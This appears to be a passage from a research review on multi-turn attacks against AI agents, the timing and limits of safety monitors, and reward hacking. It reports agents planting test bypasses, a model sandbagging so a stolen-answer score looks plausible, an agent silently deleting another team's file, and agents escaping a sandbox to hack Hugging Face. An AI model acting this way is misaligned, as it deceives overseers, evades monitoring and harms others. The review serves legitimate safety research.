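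*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the limits on an attack can affect its success. It compared five multi-turn attacks, first with up to 50 messages each and then with at most 10 and no restarts. The success rate of X-Teaming, which can start again with a new strategy, fell from 56.6% to 31.8% against GPT-5, while Crescendo's stayed at about 24%. The choice of judge sometimes had an even larger effect. One attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. The benchmark has no single-message attacks, so it can't show what a conversation adds, but differences of this size could easily hide the effect of a route or be mistaken for it.

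An average can also hide where the multi-turn advantage comes from. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make unauthorised payments. Among attacks that used forged receipts, 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts led to a payment, compared with 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts. The six other kinds of attack combined led to 18 payments in the multi-turn tests and 9 in the single-turn tests, out of more than 34,000 attempts in each format. Almost the whole advantage came from one technique, in one cluster of sessions. An older comparison, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), found that some models were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks and others to single-turn attacks, although it ran each prompt only once.

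### Searching without a conversation

There is less evidence that a search can find these states without a conversation. The best comes from *David vs. Goliath* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train one AI agent to attack another. One version of the attacker had up to three turns, and the other had a single message with a higher length limit. On the hardest tasks, their best success rates during training were 77.4% and 73.1%, respectively. The single-message attacker used little of the extra length and settled on messages of about 70 tokens.

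This attacker never saw a multi-turn attack to condense, so its success is evidence that single-message search can find the errors. However, the comparison didn't match the amount of text or, as far as the paper reports, the number of attempts. The multi-turn attacker also had only three turns. Similar success rates don't mean that the two attackers found the same errors, so a defender who fixed everything the single-message attacker found might still be vulnerable to the multi-turn one.

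For chat models, there is strong evidence that the final state is enough. There is also evidence that an attacker can often, but not always, reach such a state in one message. Researchers have largely not tested whether a search would have found the same states without any conversations.

The route is likely to matter more for reaching the state when an agent acts in the world, because a user can paste a long text into one message but can't paste in a sent email or a completed payment. *AgentLAB* includes "tool chaining" attacks, which divide a harmful task into tool calls that look harmless one at a time. An attacker can't skip these calls, because they are part of the harm. Tool chaining succeeded 73.3% of the time against Claude 4.5, compared with 27.2% for attacks that tried to persuade it to do the whole task. The chaining attacks had up to 20 turns and the persuasion attacks had 7,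 so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the route either.

### Experiments that would settle it

A conversation changes the text that the target receives and gives the attacker replies to learn from. Comparing three attackers could separate these effects, if each had the same number of calls to the target, the same judge and the same opportunity to discard weak attempts beforehand.

| Attacker | Learns from the target's replies | Target receives the earlier messages |
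|---|---|---|
| Sends unrelated single messages | no | no |
| Revises a single message after each reply | yes | no |
| Holds a conversation | yes | yes |

If revising a message works better than sending unrelated ones, the attacker gains by learning. The history itself affects the target if a conversation works better than revising. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a design close to this. Its conversations have at most five turns, and it adjusts the single-message methods to call the target about as often. One of these methods, PAIR, revises its message up to five times, and the target sees only the latest version.

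Another experiment would test repair directly by training one copy of a model on failures from a single-message search and another on the same number of failures from conversations. Developers would then train a new conversational attacker against each copy, since KataGo's repairs looked much better against old attackers than against new ones. If both copies resisted equally well, single-message searches would be finding the errors that matter. If the copy trained on conversations did much better, conversations would be exposing errors that single-message searches miss. The result could change as models improve, just as the trick in MONA's loan task worked in one step at first and later needed two.

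Testers can also check whether an agent's mistake comes from the conversation or from the state of its environment. They can save the files, messages and records at the end of an attack and give them to a fresh agent with no memory of the attack. If the fresh agent makes the same mistake, the environment is misleading it, and clearing an agent's context would not help. If it judges the situation correctly, the conversation caused the mistake, and resetting the context could have prevented it.

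## Is there a warning before the failure?

Supporters of sequential monitoring expect slow steering to leave evidence that accumulates until it triggers an alarm, while those who favor caps and resets think some attackers will leave too little evidence or finish before the alarm. Go offers some evidence for both views. KataGo's confidence often collapsed only one move before the capture, but its opponent's network registered the change gradually.

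A warning is useful only if steering changes something the monitor measures and the alarm comes early enough for someone to act on it.

### Drifting readings in four simulated robots

Hong's experiment with walking robots tests both requirements. For each of four robots, a separate network learned to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. Monitors watched the prediction error, which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual readings. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. From step 300, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings that grew by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at every step:

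$$\text{offset}_t = \varepsilon\,(t - 300)$$

One monitor compared a smoothed average of the error with its normal level. Another measured how much the error varied within 50 steps, and a third checked for individual errors that would be rare in normal operation. Hong tried 16 drift rates between 0.0001 and 0.5, with 80 runs per condition.

The share of runs with an alarm rose from almost 0% to almost 100% within a narrow range of drift rates. For the first monitor, this threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004 on a running robot called HalfCheetah, depending on the monitor's settings, and between 0.007 and 0.012 on a one-legged robot called Hopper. A more accurate prediction network didn't help. On HalfCheetah, the threshold was about the same for the largest network, which had an average error of 0.145, as for the smallest, which had an average error of 0.254. Hong attributes this to the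 monitor measuring errors relative to their normal spread, which also shrinks when predictions improve.

Hong describes slower drift as absorbed into normal variation, but the threshold also depends on the length of the runs. A drift of 0.0003 per step produces an offset of 0.21 by the end of a run, and a drift half as fast would need another 700 steps to reach the same offset. The experiment therefore shows that slow drift can stay hidden for 700 steps, but longer runs might have revealed it.

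### The drift that no monitor saw

Hong also tried a periodic drift, which moved the readings up and down in a cycle of 100 steps:

$$\text{offset}_t = \varepsilon \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,(t-300)}{100}\right)$$

No monitor detected periodic drift on any robot at any intensity. Hong concludes that monitors of this kind are inherently unable to detect it, because the upward and downward deviations cancel out.

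Comparing periodic drift with steady drift at the same $\varepsilon$ is misleading because the steady offset becomes much larger. It grows to $700\varepsilon$ by the end of a run, while the periodic offset never exceeds $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the steady offset reaches 7 and the periodic offset stays within 0.01. Hong found that at this setting, steady drift raised the power of the error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it about normal. The difference in offset size could explain this result without any cancellation.

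However, the size of the offset doesn't explain the whole result. At the highest intensity, the periodic offset peaks at 0.5. On HalfCheetah, the most sensitive settings began to detect a steady drift of 0.0003, which reaches an offset of only 0.21, so they might have been expected to detect some of the periodic drift too. Cancellation is a doubtful explanation, because a large offset in either direction should raise the squared distance.

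The false alarms are also puzzling. On a robot called Walker2d, the monitors raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift, yet Hong reports almost no alarms under periodic drift. An extra disturbance should not make false alarms disappear, so the two experiments may have counted alarms differently. A better test would give both kinds of drift the same maximum offset and count alarms the same way.

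### Too late for the one-legged robot

Hopper's fall, mentioned in the first section, is a clearer case of a warning that comes too late. At a drift of 0.05 per step, Hopper fell after about 25 steps, but the monitors needed 50. Intermediate speeds of drift were the most dangerous, because monitors had time to react to somewhat slower drift, and much faster drift produced an unmistakable signal within a few steps.

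Part of the delay comes from the monitors' design, since one of them uses a 50-step window. Shorter windows react sooner but tend to cause more false alarms. Hong also tried CUSUM, the running total described earlier, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. CUSUM assumes that normal scores vary around a stable level, but the prediction error did not. A baseline that follows ordinary changes might fix this, but an attacker could then shift the baseline, as with the detector in the first section.

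A monitor can also detect a problem sooner by watching something other than the reward. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) disturbed trained agents in 168 trials and compared the reward with a measure of how closely the agent's actions and their results were linked. The median detection delay was 42 observation windows with this measure and 184 with the reward, which changed only after poor performance had built up over whole episodes.

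### A running total needs something to add

Robots' sensor readings are already numbers with a known normal range, but a monitor for an AI agent that reads emails and web pages first has to turn each piece of text into a score. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested whether adding up such scores can reveal malicious instructions spread over a run when each one scores too low to set off an alarm.

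The detector gave each piece of text a score between 0 and 1, with an alarm at 0.50. Corll then applied CUSUM, which keeps a running total. Each step added its score minus a baseline, and the total could not fall below zero. The baseline was the median score for harmless text, about 0.43 to 0.45 depending on the test. The table uses a baseline of 0.45 and assumes four suspicious steps in a row.

| Score of each step | Does a single step set off the alarm? | Running total after four steps |
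|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | no | 0 |
| 0.46 | no | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | no | 0.16 |
| 0.52 | yes, the first one | not needed |

The running total adds information only for scores between 0.45 and 0.50. A thousand steps scoring below that range contribute no more than a single step does. Ordinary steps between higher-scoring ones also reduce the total. If a harmless step scoring 0.42 follows each step scoring 0.49, the total never exceeds 0.07.

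Corll measured how much the malicious instructions raised the highest running total in a run, and compared this with the effect of adding harmless text to similar runs. In tasks where the agent copied or uploaded code repositories, a randomly chosen attack raised the total more than a randomly chosen harmless addition with probability 0.708, compared with 0.5 by chance. The highest single score did not separate the two groups (0.417), so the difference came from scores accumulating over the run.

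This comparison had only four attacks and six harmless additions, so 0.708 means the attack ranked above the harmless addition in 17 of 24 possible pairs. Two of the attacks also used the same task. On a wider range of actions, such as downloading files, the figure was 0.167, and none of the three attacks raised the total. The detector gave almost every action there a score near 0.42, malicious or not. Corll tried many other baselines and found none that worked.

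These numbers are too small to estimate how often accumulation helps. The negative result is still convincing, because CUSUM can work only if steering affects the scores.

### Evidence that a monitor fails to use

A flat score doesn't prove that the transcript contains no evidence. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates what the evidence allows from what a monitor does with it. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of normal transcripts and $P_1$ the distribution of transcripts in which something has gone wrong. If the two kinds are equally common, the accuracy of any monitor that reads one transcript is at most

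$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.2, even a perfect monitor would be right only 60% of the time. No monitor can catch an attacker by reading one transcript if the attacker's steps produce exactly the transcripts that honest users produce.

Xu then tested how closely nine language models approached this limit. An assistant stated a piece of a customer's personal data, and the model had to decide whether the value had leaked from another customer's record. When the leaked value was as plausible as the right one, the models scored at chance, which was the best possible result. When the leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program got every case right.

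Telling the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of the shortfall came from not knowing what to look for. This is encouraging for known kinds of steering, but developers can't specify checks for kinds nobody has thought of. Detecting leaked data in a short exchange is also much simpler than detecting steering over a long series of steps.

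### What counts as an alarm in time

Most tests of monitors measure whether an alarm went off at some point in a run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures when it went off. The paper defines a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the action that completes the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

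In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25. It collects the passwords, logs in with them, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 is too early because nothing has happened yet, and by message 71 the data has already been sent.

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some attacks, the user splits a harmful goal into small requests, and in others, material that the agent reads contains a hidden harmful instruction. The table shows results for monitors based on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The team chose the best threshold for each measure, so the threshold can differ between columns.

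| What the monitor does | Split goals: caught at any time | Split goals: caught in the window | Hidden instructions: caught at any time | Hidden instructions: caught in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads everything so far, judges the overall intent | 96% | 17% | too many false alarms | too many false alarms |
| Reads everything so far, judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
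| Extracts relevant quotations, then judges those | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

For split goals, nearly all the difference between the two measures came from alarms that were too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The monitors therefore gave warning before most of these attacks succeeded, which supports the case for monitoring, but they also interrupted agents that had not yet done anything wrong. Even when the agent refused a harmful request at the point where it would otherwise have first complied, most monitors that judged the agent's actions raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases.

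But the attacks were fairly easy to notice. A monitor given only the current message caught 78% of the split goals, so many runs contained a step that was suspicious on its own, whereas gradual steering as defined here has no such step. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools, other models marked where harm began, and no attacker adapted to the monitors. Pramod and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data. When the thresholds were set beforehand, the share of split goals caught in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

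The window also ends after the last moment when an alarm would be useful. In the phishing example, an alarm at message 60 would count as in time, but the victims would already have given away their passwords.

### Stopping a run can make it worse

*StepSafe* (2026) scores early alarms more leniently, counting any alarm at or before the harmful step as a success. This makes sense when a false alarm causes little disruption, for example if a person only has to glance at the next action, but less sense when the alarm changes what the agent does.

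*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that nearly all the harm from interventions came at the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded without them. When an agent had to go back, it often abandoned a correct answer and switched to a worse strategy, which set off more interventions.

Agents also repair many of their early mistakes. In *TrajDebug*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people mark every error in 50 failed agent runs. Besides the one error that caused each failure, there were 331 others, and the agents later repaired 62% of these. A monitor that raised the alarm at every mistake would mostly interrupt agents over errors they would later fix. These mistakes were unintentional, though, and an attacker has no reason to undo a successful step.

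The clearest evidence that a timely alarm does not guarantee a better outcome comes from robots. *RESCUE* (2026) measures whether an alarm comes while a run can still be saved, and whether acting on it improves the outcome. Its 15 combinations of monitor and test setting were each checked on five measures of detection and timing, and they passed 61 of the 75 checks. Yet intervening was no better than never intervening in any of the 15. Five combinations did better than random alarms at the same rate, but so did a deliberately misleading signal in all four settings where it was tested.

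### Do longer runs hide the evidence?

Gradual steering takes many steps, so a monitor has to work on long transcripts. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models as monitors of an agent that paid a user's debts. In some runs the agent paid the wrong person, or split a forbidden payment into several smaller ones. The team lengthened the runs with ordinary activity, such as searching emails and files, and had each model give a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

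In runs of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as the monitor, gave harmful and harmless runs almost the same average suspicion score. Its scores for harmless runs had risen, sometimes above those for harmful ones. Its ability to tell them apart fell most when it had to combine scattered facts, as it must to detect gradual steering.

A two-stage version did much better. One model listed the relevant facts in neutral terms, and another judged only the list. For most kinds of violation, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points. It also stopped the monitors from refusing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused every request to evaluate split payments in runs of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. The two-stage version had an advantage in this comparison because its instructions named the facts to collect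 for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour.

The two-stage version also helped some models more than others. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven, gained little on the more complex kinds of violation.

Qi and colleagues tested seven models on a related task, finding the exact step that caused a failed run, and average accuracy also fell as runs grew longer. The highest accuracy was 52.5% on customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps and 17.4% on programming tasks averaging 120 steps. The two kinds of task differ in more than length, and finding one exact step is harder than noticing that something is wrong.

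In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for agents with a secret side task. Their monitor read the reasoning that the agent wrote while it worked. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of secret tasks it caught by the share of ordinary runs it correctly passed. For an agent based on Kimi-K2.6, the score generally rose with the number of steps, and it approached the maximum of 1 in long runs when the agent wasn't told to hide the task. Telling the agent to hide the task lowered the score mainly in short runs.

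The two findings are compatible because the extra length came from different things. Yang's team added ordinary activity, which gave the monitor more to read but no more evidence. In the study by Yong and colleagues, an agent that needed more steps also had to write more reasoning, and each step was another chance to reveal the secret task. However, the longer runs also tended to involve harder side tasks, and the analysis covered only runs in which the agent completed the secret task.

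Longer steering should therefore be easier for a monitor to detect when each step leaves some trace, and harder when the attacker can fill the time with ordinary work. An outside attacker in a conversation writes no private reasoning for the monitor to read, so the more hopeful result applies mainly to steering by the agent itself.

### Reading the model's gradients in conversation

Some monitors examine the model's internals. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested one called GradSafe, which was designed for single requests. GradSafe pairs a request with the compliant opening "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe measures how closely a new request's gradient matches the direction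 typical of known harmful ones.

The team applied this to conversations by scoring each window of consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score. The attacks were 537 conversations written by people. With a three-message window, a random attack scored higher than a random harmless conversation written by a language model 98% of the time. The figure was 76% when the attacks were compared with 2,000 real chatbot conversations. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the model-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones.

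The table shows the same ranking measure on real conversations. The figures for Crescendo, the gradually escalating attack described earlier, cover 149 successful attacks.

| Text scored together | Attacks written by people, Llama 3.1 8B | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Attacks written by people, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 81% | 50% | 56% |
| Three messages | 76% | 31% | 57% |
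| Seven messages | 74% | 30% | 55% |
| All messages | 74% | 32% | 59% |

On Llama, more context made detection worse. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. Successful Crescendo attacks usually scored below ordinary conversations when the window covered several messages, even though they weren't designed to evade GradSafe. The attack messages were formal and neutral, while real users sometimes write about sensitive subjects in emotional language. On Qwen, detection was close to chance, and scoring the full history worked best.

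This is strong evidence against using GradSafe to warn of gradual escalation, but weaker evidence against using conversation history in general. Joining messages into one text is a crude way to combine them, and the classifier described earlier improved when it combined turns in a way it had learned. GradSafe also saw only the user's messages. In a Crescendo attack, the harmful material often appears first in the model's replies, so a monitor that reads the replies has more evidence, but its warning may come only after harm has begun.

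### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Monitors trained on an agent's log of tool calls have produced some of the best reported results. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small network to read the whole log, detect whether hidden instructions had taken over the agent, and mark the steps the attack affected. On tasks that did not appear in training, the network caught 98.5% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary runs. It also caught 93.2% of attacks in which the agent carried on with its work and obeyed the instruction several steps later, compared with 17.1% for a simple baseline.

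These results don't show how early DriftNet could have raised an alarm, because it read complete logs and could use later steps to judge earlier ones. The logs were also only 3 to 11 steps long, and one language model wrote all of them.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) rebuilt the design, because its code and weights were not available, and tested it along with several other detectors. Their version was nearly perfect on the original kind of data, but so was a method that only counted words. This suggests the artificial logs contained giveaways unrelated to the attacks. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training logs and fewer than 5% of successful attacks.

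They then tested detectors on AgentDojo, a separate collection of recorded agent runs. The rebuilt DriftNet ranked attacks above ordinary runs 48% of the time, no better than guessing. When they trained the same design on other tasks from AgentDojo, it did so 96% of the time. The design can therefore learn to recognise attacks, but what it learned from the earlier collection did not help on AgentDojo.

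To test the detector on unfamiliar tools, the team rebuilt it with one area of work, such as banking or programming, left out of the training data. It still ranked attacks above harmless runs at least 90% of the time, but the alarm threshold no longer suited the new scores. In banking, the detector caught only 35% of attacks, and in web browsing, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain an attack. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise about one false alarm among the other 980 runs. At 10.6%, it would raise about 104, so even if it caught every attack, about five out of six alarms would be false.

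A general language model did better on unfamiliar data. AlignmentCheck, a published monitoring prompt, instructs a model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. With no training on either collection, the model ranked an attack above an ordinary AgentDojo run 93% of the time. If 2% of runs contained attacks, the standard alarm rule with an open-weight model would still produce about nine false alarms for every real one. Abbasi and colleagues also scored only finished runs, so their results can show that a run contains evidence of an attack but not whether the evidence appears in time.

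### Comparing the alarm with the last chance to act

A direct test would measure the time left between the alarm and irreversible harm. Let $t_{\text{alarm}}$ be the step at which the alarm goes off and $t_{\text{last}}$ the last step at which somebody could still prevent the harm. The margin is

$$M = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

If people need $r$ steps to respond, a warning is useful only when $M \ge r$. Evaluations should report the share of all attacks that meet this condition at a fixed false-alarm rate, counting missed attacks as failures. *StepShield* (2026) measures how many steps pass between the first bad action and the alarm, but it averages only over attacks the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only obvious attacks can look fast. The delay is also hard to interpret without $t_{\text{last}}$, because ten steps may be harmless in a long research task but too many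 if the third step sends money.

Researchers can find $t_{\text{last}}$ by saving the environment at every step and letting a competent person or program take over from each saved state. The last state from which the takeover prevents the harm marks $t_{\text{last}}$. In Go, KataGo's last chance to save its stones came on average six to eight moves before the capture, so an alarm one move before it would have come at least five moves too late. For agents that use computers, the same method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, including its files, accounts and sent messages.

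The attacker should also know how the monitor works and be able to choose the attack's speed, since Hong's one-legged robot was most at risk at intermediate speeds. Testers would have to report the margin at the most damaging speed they can find. They would also have to measure false alarms on real work of the same length, because artificial conversations made GradSafe look far better than it was. If the margin stayed above $r$ under those conditions, monitoring could be a main defence against slow steering. Otherwise, developers would need limits that work without an alarm.

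## Do trained agents steer their own evaluation in practice?

In the MONA team's experiments, ordinary training taught agents to create situations in which their evaluator would make mistakes, but the team had designed the tasks to make this possible. People who want to change how agents are trained expect agents that spend hours on real work to do the same, because they have time to set up such situations. Others think most cheating is much simpler. If agents mainly copy answer files, developers can hide the files and avoid the performance loss that MONA would probably cause.

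The disagreement is therefore about how often cheating requires steering. An agent that copies an answer file cheats in one step, even if it spent forty commands looking for the file. MONA would still reward that step if the copied answer scored immediately, so it would help only against tricks that need preparation, like the one with the camera and boxes.

### Cheating on very long programming tasks

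In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler or rewriting Kubernetes in another programming language (Kubernetes manages software across many computers). They estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each project, and gave the agents 2 to 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted every project five times, for a total of 1,300 trials. The researchers then used a language model to help audit the full log of each trial for signs of cheating.

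| What the audit found | Tasks, of 20 | Trials, of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to exploit the grader or the environment | 15 | 179 (13.8%) |
| The agent submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass | 10 | 132 (10.2%) |
| The bypass earned a reward | 0 | 0 |

The rates varied between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its 200 trials and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, but attempted exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. If training sometimes rewarded exploits that used so few tokens, agents would have a strong incentive to prefer them to honest work.

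None of these figures distinguishes one-step cheating from steering, and the length of an attempt doesn't reliably show which occurred. In one trial on the Kubernetes task, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for about 25 steps, concluded that the job was infeasible, and looked for a way around the tests. The grader restored the original test files before running them, which should have undone any tampering. But after the files were restored, a build script in the agent's project emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones.

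To pass, a project needed at least 3,000 successful tests and no failures. Emptying the real tests alone would have left too few successes, and adding dummy tests alone would have left the real failures, so the trick needed both. However, an agent can write both parts into one file with one command, so the trick takes one step if we count commands and two if we count operations in the script. The grader's integrity checks caught it, along with every other bypass that agents submitted for this task.

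A long run can also end in a short exploit. On a task about WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, Gemini 3.5 Flash did a lot of honest work before deciding, at step 1,505, to cheat on one function, which was supposed to reject invalid programs. The agent planned a version that would reject a program whenever it detected that the test expected a rejection. The plan failed because the grader rebuilt its tests from the official specification before scoring.

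The complete lack of success is good evidence that a well-defended grader can stop crude exploits. Desai and colleagues had used other agents to search for loopholes before release and patched 12. The lack of success is weaker evidence that no steering took place, because the audit detects only exploits that leave a trace. A successful trick made of ordinary-looking steps would have counted as an honest pass.

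### Feedback loops after training

An agent can also start exploiting a flawed goal without further training. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this in-context reward hacking. A deployed model's outputs change the world, and those changes later become part of its input. If the model keeps adjusting its outputs to improve a flawed measure, this feedback loop optimises the measure without changing the model's weights.

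In one of Pan's experiments, GPT-4 wrote posts for Twitter and revised them over repeated rounds of feedback. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Instructing the model to avoid toxic posts did not prevent the rise in toxicity, and a second toxicity classifier gave similar results. When four GPT-4 agents competed, engagement and toxicity both rose again.

A simple calculation shows how small changes can add up in such a loop. Suppose that in each round a model writes two variations on its latest post and keeps the more engaging one. The variations differ randomly in engagement and toxicity, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two qualities is $\rho$. The better of two random draws is on average $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, above the mean. After $n$ rounds, toxicity has therefore risen by an average of

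$$\Delta = \frac{\rho\, n}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, each round adds about 0.17, so ten rounds add about 1.7. The tenth post is much more toxic than the first, although nobody chose a post for its toxicity and consecutive posts differ little on average.

Pan found another form of the loop in simulated tasks with software tools. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used error messages to work around obstacles, and they took more unsafe actions as they tried to work around more errors. For example, an agent that cannot make a payment because an account has too little money might take the money from another account without asking.

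These loops are gradual, but they may not involve steering in the strict sense. A single toxic post might have attracted as much attention without the milder posts before it. In that case, the earlier rounds helped the model find the post but were not necessary for its effect. The experiments also used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude 3 family, which are several generations old. MONA would not directly stop a loop that operates after training, so developers would have to change the measure, limit the number of rounds, or check the outputs for side effects.

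### Training that teaches models to please the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training makes a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes its grader rewards. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

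They made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then received a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the copies broke the promise:

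| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so the growth in the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In 14 coding tests, where the beliefs were about things such as programming style, the average also moved towards the grader's preferences during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

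Breaking a promise is a single choice, so the experiment measures a motive for steering, not steering itself. The motive matters because a model that chooses actions based on what its grader will approve has a reason to arrange what the grader sees, though this test gave the model no opportunity to do so.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case closer to steering, from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To get a high score past a reviewer, it would need both the stolen answers and the deliberate errors. This single case doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

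### Cheating rates in current agents

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives more recent rates. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

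GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lower rates could come from very few scenarios, since an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%.

These rates cover every kind of cheating. In one example that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The deletion alone freed the space, so the agent cheated in one step. The tracker's overall rate does not separate such cases from those in which an agent had to set up the conditions for cheating first.

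A more serious incident in July 2026 took several steps. A group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026, a Ukrainian news report). Leaving the test environment earned the agents nothing by itself, but they had to leave to reach Hugging Face. This was multi-step reward hacking but not gradual steering, because breaking into another company's systems is a conspicuous step, and a monitor that judged each action separately could in principle have caught it.

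### Finding the hack in a long log

If an agent does steer its evaluation, current models often fail to detect this afterwards, even with the complete log. Detection is easier then than during the run, because the reader already knows how the run ended.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents HackBench, a benchmark built from 169 logs of AI agents that cheated while doing machine-learning research. Monitors had to name the exact commands in each hack. Their F1 score combines the share of named commands that were correct with the share of hacking commands they found. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100. For comparison, a monitor would score 67 on a one-command hack if it named the right command and one wrong one.

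A typical log had 264 commands. The median number of hacking commands was one, which suggests that one-step cheating was common in this collection. But the average was 7.8 hacking commands and the maximum was 383, and Li and colleagues say that hacks often had several steps spread through the log.

The command counts are still a poor measure of steering, because one command can create a whole program and 383 commands may repeat the same trick. The labels may also omit preparation that looks ordinary. A language model inserted the hacks in 128 of the 169 logs, so the typical length partly reflects how the team made the benchmark. In only the other 41 did agents come up with the hacks during their own work, and in early trials agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

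In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public collections of reward hacking and honest work. On the 5,021 examples they used to compare monitors, the best model gave a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest example 96% of the time. But on the two collections in which agents used tools over many turns, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points.

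The collections differ in subject, length and labelling as well as in tool use, so the lower accuracy may have several causes. Quan and colleagues also left out logs of more than 32,000 tokens, where an agent would have the most opportunity for slow steering. They record whether an agent worked over several turns with tools, but list no label for hacks that required more than one step.

### What the grader and the host system add

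In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result when they gave a language model only the task, the agent's log and the final score. The model's judgments about whether the agent had cheated were correct 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest agents.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a log does not contain enough information for reliable detection. But the model was right only about 36% of the time, while guessing would have been right about half the time. Reversing every answer would have given about 64% accuracy, so the logs apparently contained some information that the model misread. It may have reacted to suspicious-looking attempts that had no effect and missed less obvious ones that did.

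In one theorem-proving run, the agent tried to tamper with a stored build file, but the change never reached the grader. The agent also submitted a proof with a setting that switched off the proof checker's final check, and the invalid proof earned full marks. Both actions appear in the log, but a reader must know how the grader works and which files it received to tell which one produced the score.

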